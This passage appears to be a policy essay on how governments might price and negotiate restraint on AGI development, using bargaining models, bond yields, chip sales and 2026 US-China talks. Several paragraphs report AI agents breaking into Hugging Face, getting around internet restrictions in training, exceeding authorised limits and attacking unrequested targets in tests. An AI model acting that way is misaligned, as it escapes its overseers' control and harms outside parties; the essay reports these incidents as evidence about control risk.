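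Chinese officials have talked more about using AI and having access to it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and devices in key sectors by 2027. A month earlier Premier Li Qiang had warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation. These statements may be sincere, but a country trying to catch up would also want others to believe them.

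None of these statements includes a figure, and none was an answer to an offer. As far as the public record shows, no government has told another in a negotiation that its AGI option is priceless, and neither Washington nor Beijing has been asked to name a price in the dialogue they agreed to in September 2026. Trump's remark about brakes comes closest, because it is a refusal in advance. Brazil went further in 1967, when its delegate told a negotiating committee that nothing could compensate for giving up peaceful nuclear technology. The United States or China may make a similar claim for AGI, but for now a counterparty has to infer their reservation prices from what they do.

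### What a believer would spend

Russell told the Senate that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to build AGI, roughly ten times the same period's budget for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research. At the hearing he mentioned a figure of about $10 billion a month for AGI start-ups, and FedScoop reports him saying that no government agency could match such resources. He called the investment a rounding error compared with the prize.

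Spending has grown since. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year. That is about $60 billion a month, though not all of it is for AI. The annual total is still only one part in 19,000 of Russell's $14 quadrillion.

Governments spend much less. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones, out of a total defence request of about $1 trillion. China set up a national AI investment fund in January 2025 with about $8 billion, although provinces and state banks provide more. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American output in a year, equivalent to about $120 billion today. The four companies plan to spend six times that, but no American government AI programme comes near $120 billion, despite the comparison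 with the Manhattan Project in Trump's order.

If a government declines to spend more on winning, we can infer an upper limit on how much it values winning. Suppose that it values winning at *V*, and that spending *C* would raise its chance of winning by *d*. If it reasons by expected value, it should spend whenever *d* times *V* is more than *C*, so a government that declines is acting as if *V* were less than *C*/*d*. If another $100 billion would raise the chance by one percentage point, declining implies that winning is worth less than $10 trillion to it. If the money would raise the chance by only a hundredth of a point, the limit is $1 quadrillion.

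Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, so the ceiling alone is not very useful. There are reasons to think *d* is small. The companies are already spending heavily, and extra public money might mostly bid up the price of scarce chips, electricity and engineers. A government that expects its companies to win without its help could value AGI very highly and still spend little on it.

Politics also limits budgets. A finance minister who believed in a $1 quadrillion payoff would still have to persuade a legislature to approve the money, and voters want hospitals and pensions this year. But the limit can rise a long way when enough people are convinced. The United States was spending close to 40 per cent of its output on the military by the end of the Second World War. Low spending on AGI therefore suggests that a near-infinite valuation, if some leaders hold it, has not spread to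 the people who approve budgets. This matters for an agreement in the United States, where the Senate would have to approve a treaty and the House would share control of the money.

Spending may also understate what a government would demand in exchange for restraint. A government might refuse to pay $100 billion to speed up its companies and still demand far more than that to stop them, since stopping would wipe out existing investments, jobs and tax revenue. A low budget suggests that a claim of infinite value is exaggerated, but it doesn't show that the government would accept a small payment for restraint.

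### Selling chips to the rival

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. He excluded the company's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Allowing these sales seems strange for a government that believes leadership in AGI is priceless, since advanced chips are among the main things a competitor needs.

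Suppose Nvidia sold $20 billion worth of the chips, which would bring the government $5 billion, and suppose the lead in AGI is worth $1 quadrillion to the United States. A government interested only in its revenue and its lead should refuse the sale if it raises the chance of losing the lead by more than one in 200,000. Counting all $20 billion as an American gain raises that threshold only to one in 50,000. If officials believed the $1 quadrillion figure, they must have thought that selling the chips would make almost no difference to the lead, or would even help it.

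Supporters of the sale argued that it would help by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology and taking revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. If they were right, the sale is consistent with any value of *V*, however large. Members of Congress from both parties disagreed with them. The sale is much better evidence of which side won the argument in Washington than of how much the United States as a whole values AGI.

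China's conduct is no easier to interpret. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States allowed them to have. A government that put AGI above everything else would presumably take every chip it could get, unless it feared that relying on foreign chips would do it more harm later. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had assumed no data-centre sales to China in its forecast of $108 billion in quarterly revenue, so Nvidia did not expect the permission to produce much trade in the near term.

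### Pauses that nobody paid for

Two leading American developers slowed some of their own work in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

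OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Neither company received compensation for these decisions.

A company's willingness to delay AGI without compensation does not show that it places a low value on AGI. If a two-week pause lowers its chance of winning a $14 quadrillion prize by even a tenth of a percentage point, its expected winnings fall by $14 trillion. But pausing also protects the prize, because a company that loses control of its system does not collect it. Suppose that losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, and that a pause lowers the chance of losing control by half a percentage point and the chance of winning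 by a tenth of a point. The company should then pause whether the prize, *V*, is a trillion dollars or a quadrillion, because *V* multiplies both the benefit and the loss from pausing.

These pauses therefore set no upper limit on *V*. But they show that a developer with a very high valuation may want some restraint for its own sake, which should lower its reservation price. How much restraint it wants seems to depend on its rivals. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause of a few weeks is also a much smaller commitment than a treaty lasting years, and companies don't set their governments' terms.

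### What long-term interest rates imply

Savers and investors lose money if they misjudge the future. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should already be high if transformative AI is close. People who expect to be much richer later, or who expect to die, have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates.

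The standard formula for the first effect is *r* = *ρ* + *θg*, where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 per cent and *θ* is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. A 5 per cent annual risk of extinction would add about 5 percentage points, because lenders would want compensation for the chance that nobody is there to be repaid.

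Long-term real rates were far below such levels. When the post appeared, 30-year American inflation-linked bonds yielded about 1.5 per cent. Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or the markets were badly wrong. They later turned the post into an academic paper, with survey evidence from many countries that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term rates.

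The argument is much stronger against near-certainty than against a modest probability. A bond pays a fixed sum on a fixed date. If AI has made everyone extremely rich by then, the sum hardly matters, and if AI has killed everyone, nobody receives it. A buyer who puts the chance that one of these happens at *q* should therefore pay a fraction of about *q* less for the bond. For a bond maturing in *T* years, that raises the yield by −ln(1 − *q*)/*T*.

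| Chance of riches or extinction before the bond pays | Extra yield, 10-year bond | Extra yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.2 points | 0.07 points |
| 10 per cent | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25 per cent | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50 per cent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90 per cent | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A 90 per cent chance would clearly show in bond yields. A 10 per cent chance would raise the 30-year yield by less than half a point, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move it that much. By late 2025 the 30-year real yield had risen to about 2.5 per cent, roughly the increase the formula gives for a 25 per cent chance. But heavier government borrowing and tighter central-bank policy could explain the rise just as well, and long-term yields fell on average after the major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. A 2 per cent chance that one state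 gains lasting dominance, as in the earlier chain of conditions, would be too small to detect in bond yields.

Economists also disagree about whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can mean more of what people already buy, or it can mean new goods. Somebody who expects AI to produce a treatment for ageing may want to save more now to afford it, which would push rates down.

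Two papers by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, reach opposite conclusions about how advanced AI could affect interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), each household's share of the AI systems that replace human labour depends on its wealth when they arrive. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent otherwise. In the newer paper, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to more than 20. Maresca advises caution about inferring market expectations of AI from long-term bond yields.

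A further difficulty is that a trader who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect, so few people have a reason to push prices towards the right level. Chow and his co-authors can reply that savers don't need to collect, since they can borrow, spend the money now and never repay it. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent also expects an 80 per cent chance of living with the debt, and may plan for that. A trader could still profit before any disaster if other investors became frightened and rates rose, so the lack of such a rise is somewhat more informative than it would be if winning bets paid out only after extinction.

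These prices give little support to a government that claims *V* for itself, but they can't refute the claim either. Such a government would usually be claiming a small chance of a vast payoff, and bond yields are least informative about small chances.

### Why a discount from 2023 is out of date

In his testimony, Russell gave good reasons to think AGI was still some way off. He said that large language models could not add long numbers reliably, had no memory beyond the text in front of them and could not deliberate at length. He thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed. A counterparty in 2023 could have cited him to justify assigning AGI a low probability, as the Soviet experts of 1983 cited their own failures with lasers.

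He also warned against doing so. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

AI systems have since overcome several of the limits Russell listed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 it was reporting at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything longer. The best score on the hardest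 tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected version.

Progress in automating AI research matters more for a claim of lasting dominance, because a country whose systems improve their own successors might pull away from its rivals. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Its own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

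The earlier chain of invented probabilities illustrates how much this should change a counterparty's estimate. Its first condition, that AGI arrives during the treaty, had a probability of 0.5. Somebody who put it at 0.05 in 2023 and now finds 0.8 more reasonable has to multiply the probability of the grand payoff by 16. For somebody who already had 0.5, new evidence on this condition can at most double the probability of the payoff, since no probability exceeds 1. The capability evidence should therefore change estimates most for people who assumed that AGI was very unlikely.

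It has less effect on the later conditions, and the evidence on one of them, keeping control, is unfavourable. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. If such results lower the chance of keeping control from 0.5 to 0.35 while the chance of arrival rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the probability of the grand payoff rises only from 0.001 to about 0.0011.

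The probability that a lead would last could change the grand payoff more. If automated research doubled that probability, from 0.2 to 0.4, the payoff would reach about 0.0022. The evidence so far is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 for a model that anyone can download, so Chinese developers are behind but still competing. Both governments can measure the gap between the best American and Chinese models, and a claimant who says that its lead would be permanent could at least show that it is growing.

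## Proposals for AI restraint and the price each would set

Evidence about a claimant's lead would help a counterparty judge the claim, but the counterparty would still have to decide what to offer. Researchers have proposed several ways of restraining AI, and an inflated valuation would raise the price much more under some than under others. A hypothetical bargain illustrates the differences.

Suppose a claimant says AGI would be worth $1,000 trillion to it and puts its chance of getting AGI at 0.4. It asks for $400 trillion to stop, about four times world GDP in 2023. The counterparty puts the chance at 0.1 and the payoff at $50 trillion, so it values the claimant's chance at AGI at $5 trillion.

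### Cash at a discount

If the counterparty offers $5 trillion, a claimant that was exaggerating and would have settled for $3 trillion will accept. A sincere claimant will refuse, because it thinks it would be giving up 80 times as much. The counterparty may be right to discount the claimed payoff, but a sincere claimant doesn't discount it, so the offer secures no restraint from the state most determined to build AGI.

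Raising the offer doesn't help much. At $20 trillion the sincere claimant still refuses, and the exaggerator gets $17 trillion more than it needed. Cash therefore tends to go to states that never cared much about AGI, some of which would not have built it anyway. The counterparty could pay for things that have a market price, such as idle data centres, as the negotiators did with Ukraine's uranium. But most of the $400 trillion reflects the claimant's belief that it would win, which has no market price.

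### A share of whatever AGI yields

The counterparty could avoid arguing about AGI's value by promising a contingent payment, as Article V of the NPT did for canals dug with nuclear explosives. The claimant would stop its own programme, the counterparty or a joint project would build AGI later, and the claimant would receive 40 per cent of whatever it yielded. The claimant would gain nothing by naming a bigger number, because the payment would depend on the actual yield. It would receive the $400 trillion it asked for if AGI yielded $1,000 trillion, and $4 trillion if AGI yielded $10 trillion.

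The two sides would still have to agree on probabilities. A 40 per cent share matches the claimant's gamble only if safe AGI is certain under the agreement. If the chance of that is 0.8, the claimant needs half. The counterparty will also want something for its own chance of winning a race. If each side gives itself a 0.4 chance, and both think the agreement has a 0.9 chance of producing safe AGI, an equal split is worth 0.45 of the payoff to each, so both gain. If each gives itself a 0.6 chance, no split satisfies both, as in Fearon's case of two states that are each sure of winning a war. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so neither side can raise its demand without limit.

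*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a windfall clause, a treaty that would redistribute the gains from AGI after someone had built it. In the paper's model, a catastrophe would cause both rivals the same loss, whichever of them caused it. The loss therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with coming second, and a worse catastrophe does not make either state wait longer. A state prefers to go first whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* is greater than *I*, where *S* is the second state's share of the prize, *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *V* is the prize and *I* is the cost of deploying the system.

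Suppose deployment costs $10 trillion, the system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side $100 trillion. If the second state receives a 40 per cent share, the rival states in the model would wait until AGI was worth $62.5 trillion, as would a planner who counted both sides' losses. But a state that believes in the $1,000 trillion prize would expect $450 trillion from going first and $300 trillion from coming second, so it would still race. The second state's share would have to exceed 49.4 per cent to remove the temptation. A sharing clause that leaves both states free to build therefore does not completely offset the effect of a high valuation, and the necessary share approaches half when *V* is very high.

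Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the model assumes that the first state to get AGI would dominate the other in every domain. If so, nobody could make the winner pay. A treaty also could not divide dominance 40 to 60, since two states cannot each have part of the power to overrule the other.

The paper's other remedy is a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. Full deterrence would require a deposit of twice what a catastrophe would cost one side. The paper accepts that this is impossible but argues that smaller deposits would still help. A deposit could also guarantee a claimant's share of the proceeds, up to the size of the deposit. If a developer had posted $5 trillion and owed 40% of the proceeds, and AGI yielded $10 trillion, paying the claimant $4 trillion would be cheaper than losing the deposit. If AGI yielded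 $1,000 trillion, the developer would do better to forfeit the $5 trillion and keep the $400 trillion it owed. The guarantee therefore fails for the extreme payoffs that made the claim hard to price.

States could also share the technology while they are still developing it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A, and presents it as a scenario. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and countries accept a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". A winner would find it hard to take back what its rivals already knew. But the leading state would have to give up its advantage at the start and would probably want compensation.

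Publishing research might also reduce the incentive to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies competing to finish the last stage of AI development, from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. They finish in 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, as Gan points out, companies publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish, though this matters less if those rivals are parties to the same agreement.

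### Buying three years

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a three-year delay reduces the present value of a payoff by about 6 per cent. On the claimant's figures, the delay would lose $23 trillion rather than the full $400 trillion. That is still almost $8 trillion for each year of delay, because the calculation uses the same $400 trillion valuation.

The pause would have to be mutual, since a claimant that stopped alone might lose its lead as well as time. But a mutual pause also delays the counterparty, which can make its own claim. If the counterparty gives itself a 0.2 chance of the same $1,000 trillion, the delay costs it $11.5 trillion, which halves the net payment. If both sides give themselves the same chance, neither owes the other anything.

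A pause might be worth accepting even without payment if it made AGI safer. Suppose the claimant's 0.4 is the product of a 0.8 chance of getting AGI first and a 0.5 chance of keeping control of it, and that the pause does not affect its chance of being first. The claimant then loses nothing by delaying for three years if safety research during the pause raises the chance of keeping control from 0.5 to 0.53. As with the companies' pauses, the size of the payoff makes no difference.

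| Length of pause | Part of the payoff lost | Price on the claimant's figures | Chance of keeping control that would make up for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.8 per cent | $23 trillion | 53 per cent |
| 5 years | 9.4 per cent | $38 trillion | 55 per cent |
| 10 years | 18 per cent | $72 trillion | 61 per cent |
| 20 years | 33 per cent | $131 trillion | 74 per cent |

Plan A is close to the five-year row. The two governments reach their deal in 2029, stop AI development in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and start again in 2040. The 20-year row is closer to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive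 task, until it was safe, potentially for decades. For a claimant that already gave itself an 80 per cent chance of keeping control, even certain control would not make up for a delay of more than about 11 years. Such a state would want payment for a long halt, while one that expected to lose control might want the halt even without payment.

A pause of any length needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock*, whose model was used earlier to discuss reservation prices, calculates how much. In its main example, a pause by both countries is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1.0 to each. A country that secretly advances without a response gets 3.2, but if the other side detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating therefore isn't worthwhile if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 per cent. That threshold is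 fairly low, though at that level an attempt to cheat would still succeed about two times in three.

The time available for detection shrinks as a pause goes on. In the example, the lagging country would need 12 months at the start of a pause to catch up secretly with a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing while capabilities are frozen, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months. Detecting a violation that quickly requires more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. As a result, the example's 36-month agreement is no longer worth supporting after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The claimant might do better to sell the pause 18 months at a time, which on its own figures would cost about $12 trillion.

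The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens after the first country reaches top-expert AI. If that country somehow ends the danger for everyone, a 24-month pause cuts the model's probability of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If the other country keeps going until it reaches top-expert AI too, the probability after the same pause is 79 per cent. A counterparty paying for three years of restraint would need terms covering what happens after those years.

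Nobody knows what national stakes to put into such a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* sets the value of survival at 1 and the extra value of strategic control at 4, but says that "no evidence guides" these numbers and does not try to calibrate them. If we instead use the claimant's valuation, say 1,000 for control in both countries, and change nothing else, the required chance of catching a cheat in time rises from 32 to 70 per cent. But each country's gain from mutual restraint also rises about a hundredfold, because a pause cuts the risk of losing that prize from 40 to 10 per cent. The larger gain would justify far more monitoring.

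In this model, a state that sincerely thinks AGI is immensely valuable has more reason to want a verified pause. This result assumes that a pause preserves each state's share of control, so a leading state that expected its rival to use the time to catch up would not accept one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is less hopeful, judging voluntary pauses unlikely to work because they leave the reward for going first unchanged. It also warns that good monitoring could cause a crisis late in the race, if the country behind sees that its rival is about to finish and deploys an unsafe system first. It proposes combining monitoring with a share of the prize. The two papers disagree partly because *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a government time to notice cheating and restart, whereas the other model begins when the rivals are deciding whether to deploy. A pause therefore seems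 more likely to hold if it starts well before anybody is close to AGI.

### Examining the claim together

A joint technical appraisal could lower the price of a share or a pause, because both prices depend on the claimant's odds of success. Engineers from the two sides could test each other's models, measure the gap between them, and check how often the systems escape their limits. The Velikhov commission did part of this on its own when it assessed SDI.

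Shared evidence would not necessarily bring the parties together. Suppose the engineers find evidence that is four times as likely if the claimant will fail as if it will win. The claimant's estimate of its chances should fall from 0.4 to about 0.14, and the counterparty's from 0.1 to about 0.03. If both accepted the $1,000 trillion payoff, their expected values would still differ by about $116 trillion, down from $300 trillion. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely if the claimant will fail would reduce the gap to less than $6 trillion. Fearon's point that shared information should produce agreement depends on the parties starting with the same beliefs.

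The appraisal might also show that the claimant's chances were better than the counterparty thought. It could do little to test the part of the claim that raises the price most, that a lead would turn into lasting dominance, because there is nothing yet to examine.

A claimant with weak evidence would have reason to refuse an appraisal. Ukraine, for example, kept secret its review of an independent nuclear force. Refusal is some evidence of exaggeration, but a state might also refuse because it fears that inspectors would learn its secrets. Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. *Agreements Have a Clock* does not include this security risk in its monitoring costs.

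### The limit on every scheme

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information prevents some mutually beneficial bargains under any negotiating procedure. They considered a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an item is worth to them. If either might value it more, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer's value is higher while also giving both sides a reason to take part and requiring no outside money. The rewards needed to make both sides honest add up to more than the gains from the sale.

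Suppose the claimant's minimum price and the value of its restraint to the counterparty are each equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 trillion. A deal would then benefit both sides half the time. Under the best possible procedure, they reach one only if restraint is worth at least $25 trillion more to the counterparty than the claimant's minimum, which happens 28 per cent of the time. They miss only the least valuable deals, so they still get about 84 per cent of the possible gain. For them to complete every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to contribute, on average, as much as the two sides together gain from the deals.

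The schemes above reduce the problem but do not remove it. A share of the proceeds makes the claimant's private view of *V* matter less, but the claimant may also have private information about its chance of success. An appraisal narrows the range of possible values, and a pause reduces the sums at stake. If restraint is worth more to the counterparty than the highest price any claimant could sincerely demand, it can avoid failure altogether by offering everyone that price, but it will greatly overpay the exaggerators. It cannot afford such a price when the claim is near-infinite.

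### Restraint without a purchase

If a race is bad enough, each state might prefer to stop without being paid, as long as the other stops too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China are in this position with superintelligence. They start from an assumption made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that this assumption makes racing too dangerous, because racing raises the risks of war with a rival, of losing control of the system, and of handing unlimited domestic power to whoever controls it.

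One argument for AI restraint is that states face a trust dilemma, in which each does best to hold back if its rival does too. In one example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, a state does better to build regardless of what the other does.

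A state that puts a very high value on AGI could change the game. If building alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it were at least 50 per cent confident in its rival's restraint. Above 10, it would build however confident it was. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states put survival first. A government that calls AGI priceless may not put survival first, or may not have counted the risks.

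*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures everything else relative to it. The harm from losing control, *C*, can exceed 1. If *C* is high enough, each state prefers a moratorium out of self-interest. If *C* is low, both race, especially when they are closely matched. At intermediate values, a moratorium and a race are both stable in some cases, and in others the leader pauses while the state behind it races.

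A safe win is always worth 1, so a higher valuation of AGI lowers *C*. If a government thinks that losing control would cost it $500 trillion and that a safe win is worth $50 trillion, *C* is 10. If it comes to believe that a safe win is worth $1,000 trillion, *C* falls to 0.5, and a state that might have wanted a moratorium may want to race. An inflated valuation can therefore harm the state that makes it if its own leaders start to believe it. Roussel and his co-authors think that opinion is moving the other way, and cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They concede that there is currently little room for a moratorium, and the public's fears may not decide what governments do.

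Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result in a simpler model for RAND. Two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal speed and developing it faster with less care. They are likely to hurry if both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. If both think the risks are larger, cooperation is more stable, though they may still hurry. In the invented bargain, a counterparty persuaded that AGI is worth $1,000 trillion could therefore have a reason to speed up its own programme instead of paying.

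The treaty that Scher and his co-authors propose relies mainly on fear of catastrophe to persuade countries to join. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Reluctant countries could be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and might face economic sanctions if those offers were not enough. None of these incentives depends on what a country says AGI is worth to it.

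Such a treaty would require the United States to give up its technological lead, as Scher and his co-authors acknowledge. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A treaty without payments might therefore suit two states that fear superintelligence, but it would also need to discourage states that don't fear it from developing it.

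### What a rival may do if it believes the claim

Asking for $400 trillion also carries the risk that a rival will believe the claim and attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, a state that expected a rival's superintelligence to remove its ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might then use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. In one war game about an AI race, the states falling behind regularly went to war.

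They argue that a state could race without a significant risk of war only if one of three conditions held. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. It might keep its progress secret, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race would be very close and leave no time for safety. A claimant that announced its 0.4 chance of dominance would make the first two conditions less likely to hold.

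Suppose the rival believes the announcement and thinks it would lose everything if the claimant achieved dominance. An attack would have an even chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that also destroyed the rival. Attacking would cut the rival's chance of losing everything from 40 to 28 per cent, so it attacks. If it puts the claimant's chance of dominance at 2.5 per cent, as in the earlier estimate, attacking would raise its chance of losing everything to about 11 per cent. It would attack only if it put the claimant's chance above about 18 per cent.

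There are several good replies to Katzke and Futerman's argument. They accept that all-out American retaliation would threaten a rival as much as American superintelligence would, so their argument depends on the rival believing it could keep a war limited. It also depends on AI bringing a sudden leap in military power, since other states could keep up with gradual gains. A rival also has no more reason than a negotiating counterparty to believe an unsupported claim. Finally, the Soviet Union did not attack even though it overrated SDI.

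These replies make a war over an unsupported claim unlikely, but overclaiming is still risky because a rival that believes only part of the claim may speed up, steal research or build more weapons. The claimant also can't easily restrict the claim to the party it wants payment from. If it says that AGI will bring wealth, the counterparty can offer a share. If it says that AGI will bring control over others, the asking price may rise, but the counterparty also has more reason to spend the money on stopping the claimant.

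### The talks of September to November 2026

The United States and China have not yet bargained over any of these schemes. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

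In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This could be a modest start on the joint appraisal described above, since governments that test models in the same way can compare results more easily, but exchanging methods is much easier than letting a rival examine the models.

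Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the US broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. He also said the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology.

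Neither government announced a pause or a payment for restraint. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

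The two governments have put figures on other issues. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their earlier meetings produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks at Shenzhen or in China's account of the meeting.

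Trump came closest to naming terms in a television interview that week, when he suggested that the United States could let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He was talking about exports and may not follow through, but the remark suggests that he wants to keep China a few years behind, a much smaller aim than permanent dominance. A mutual pause that preserved the American lead might be compatible with that aim, but the United States would have to give up its lead under both the MIRI treaty and Plan A.
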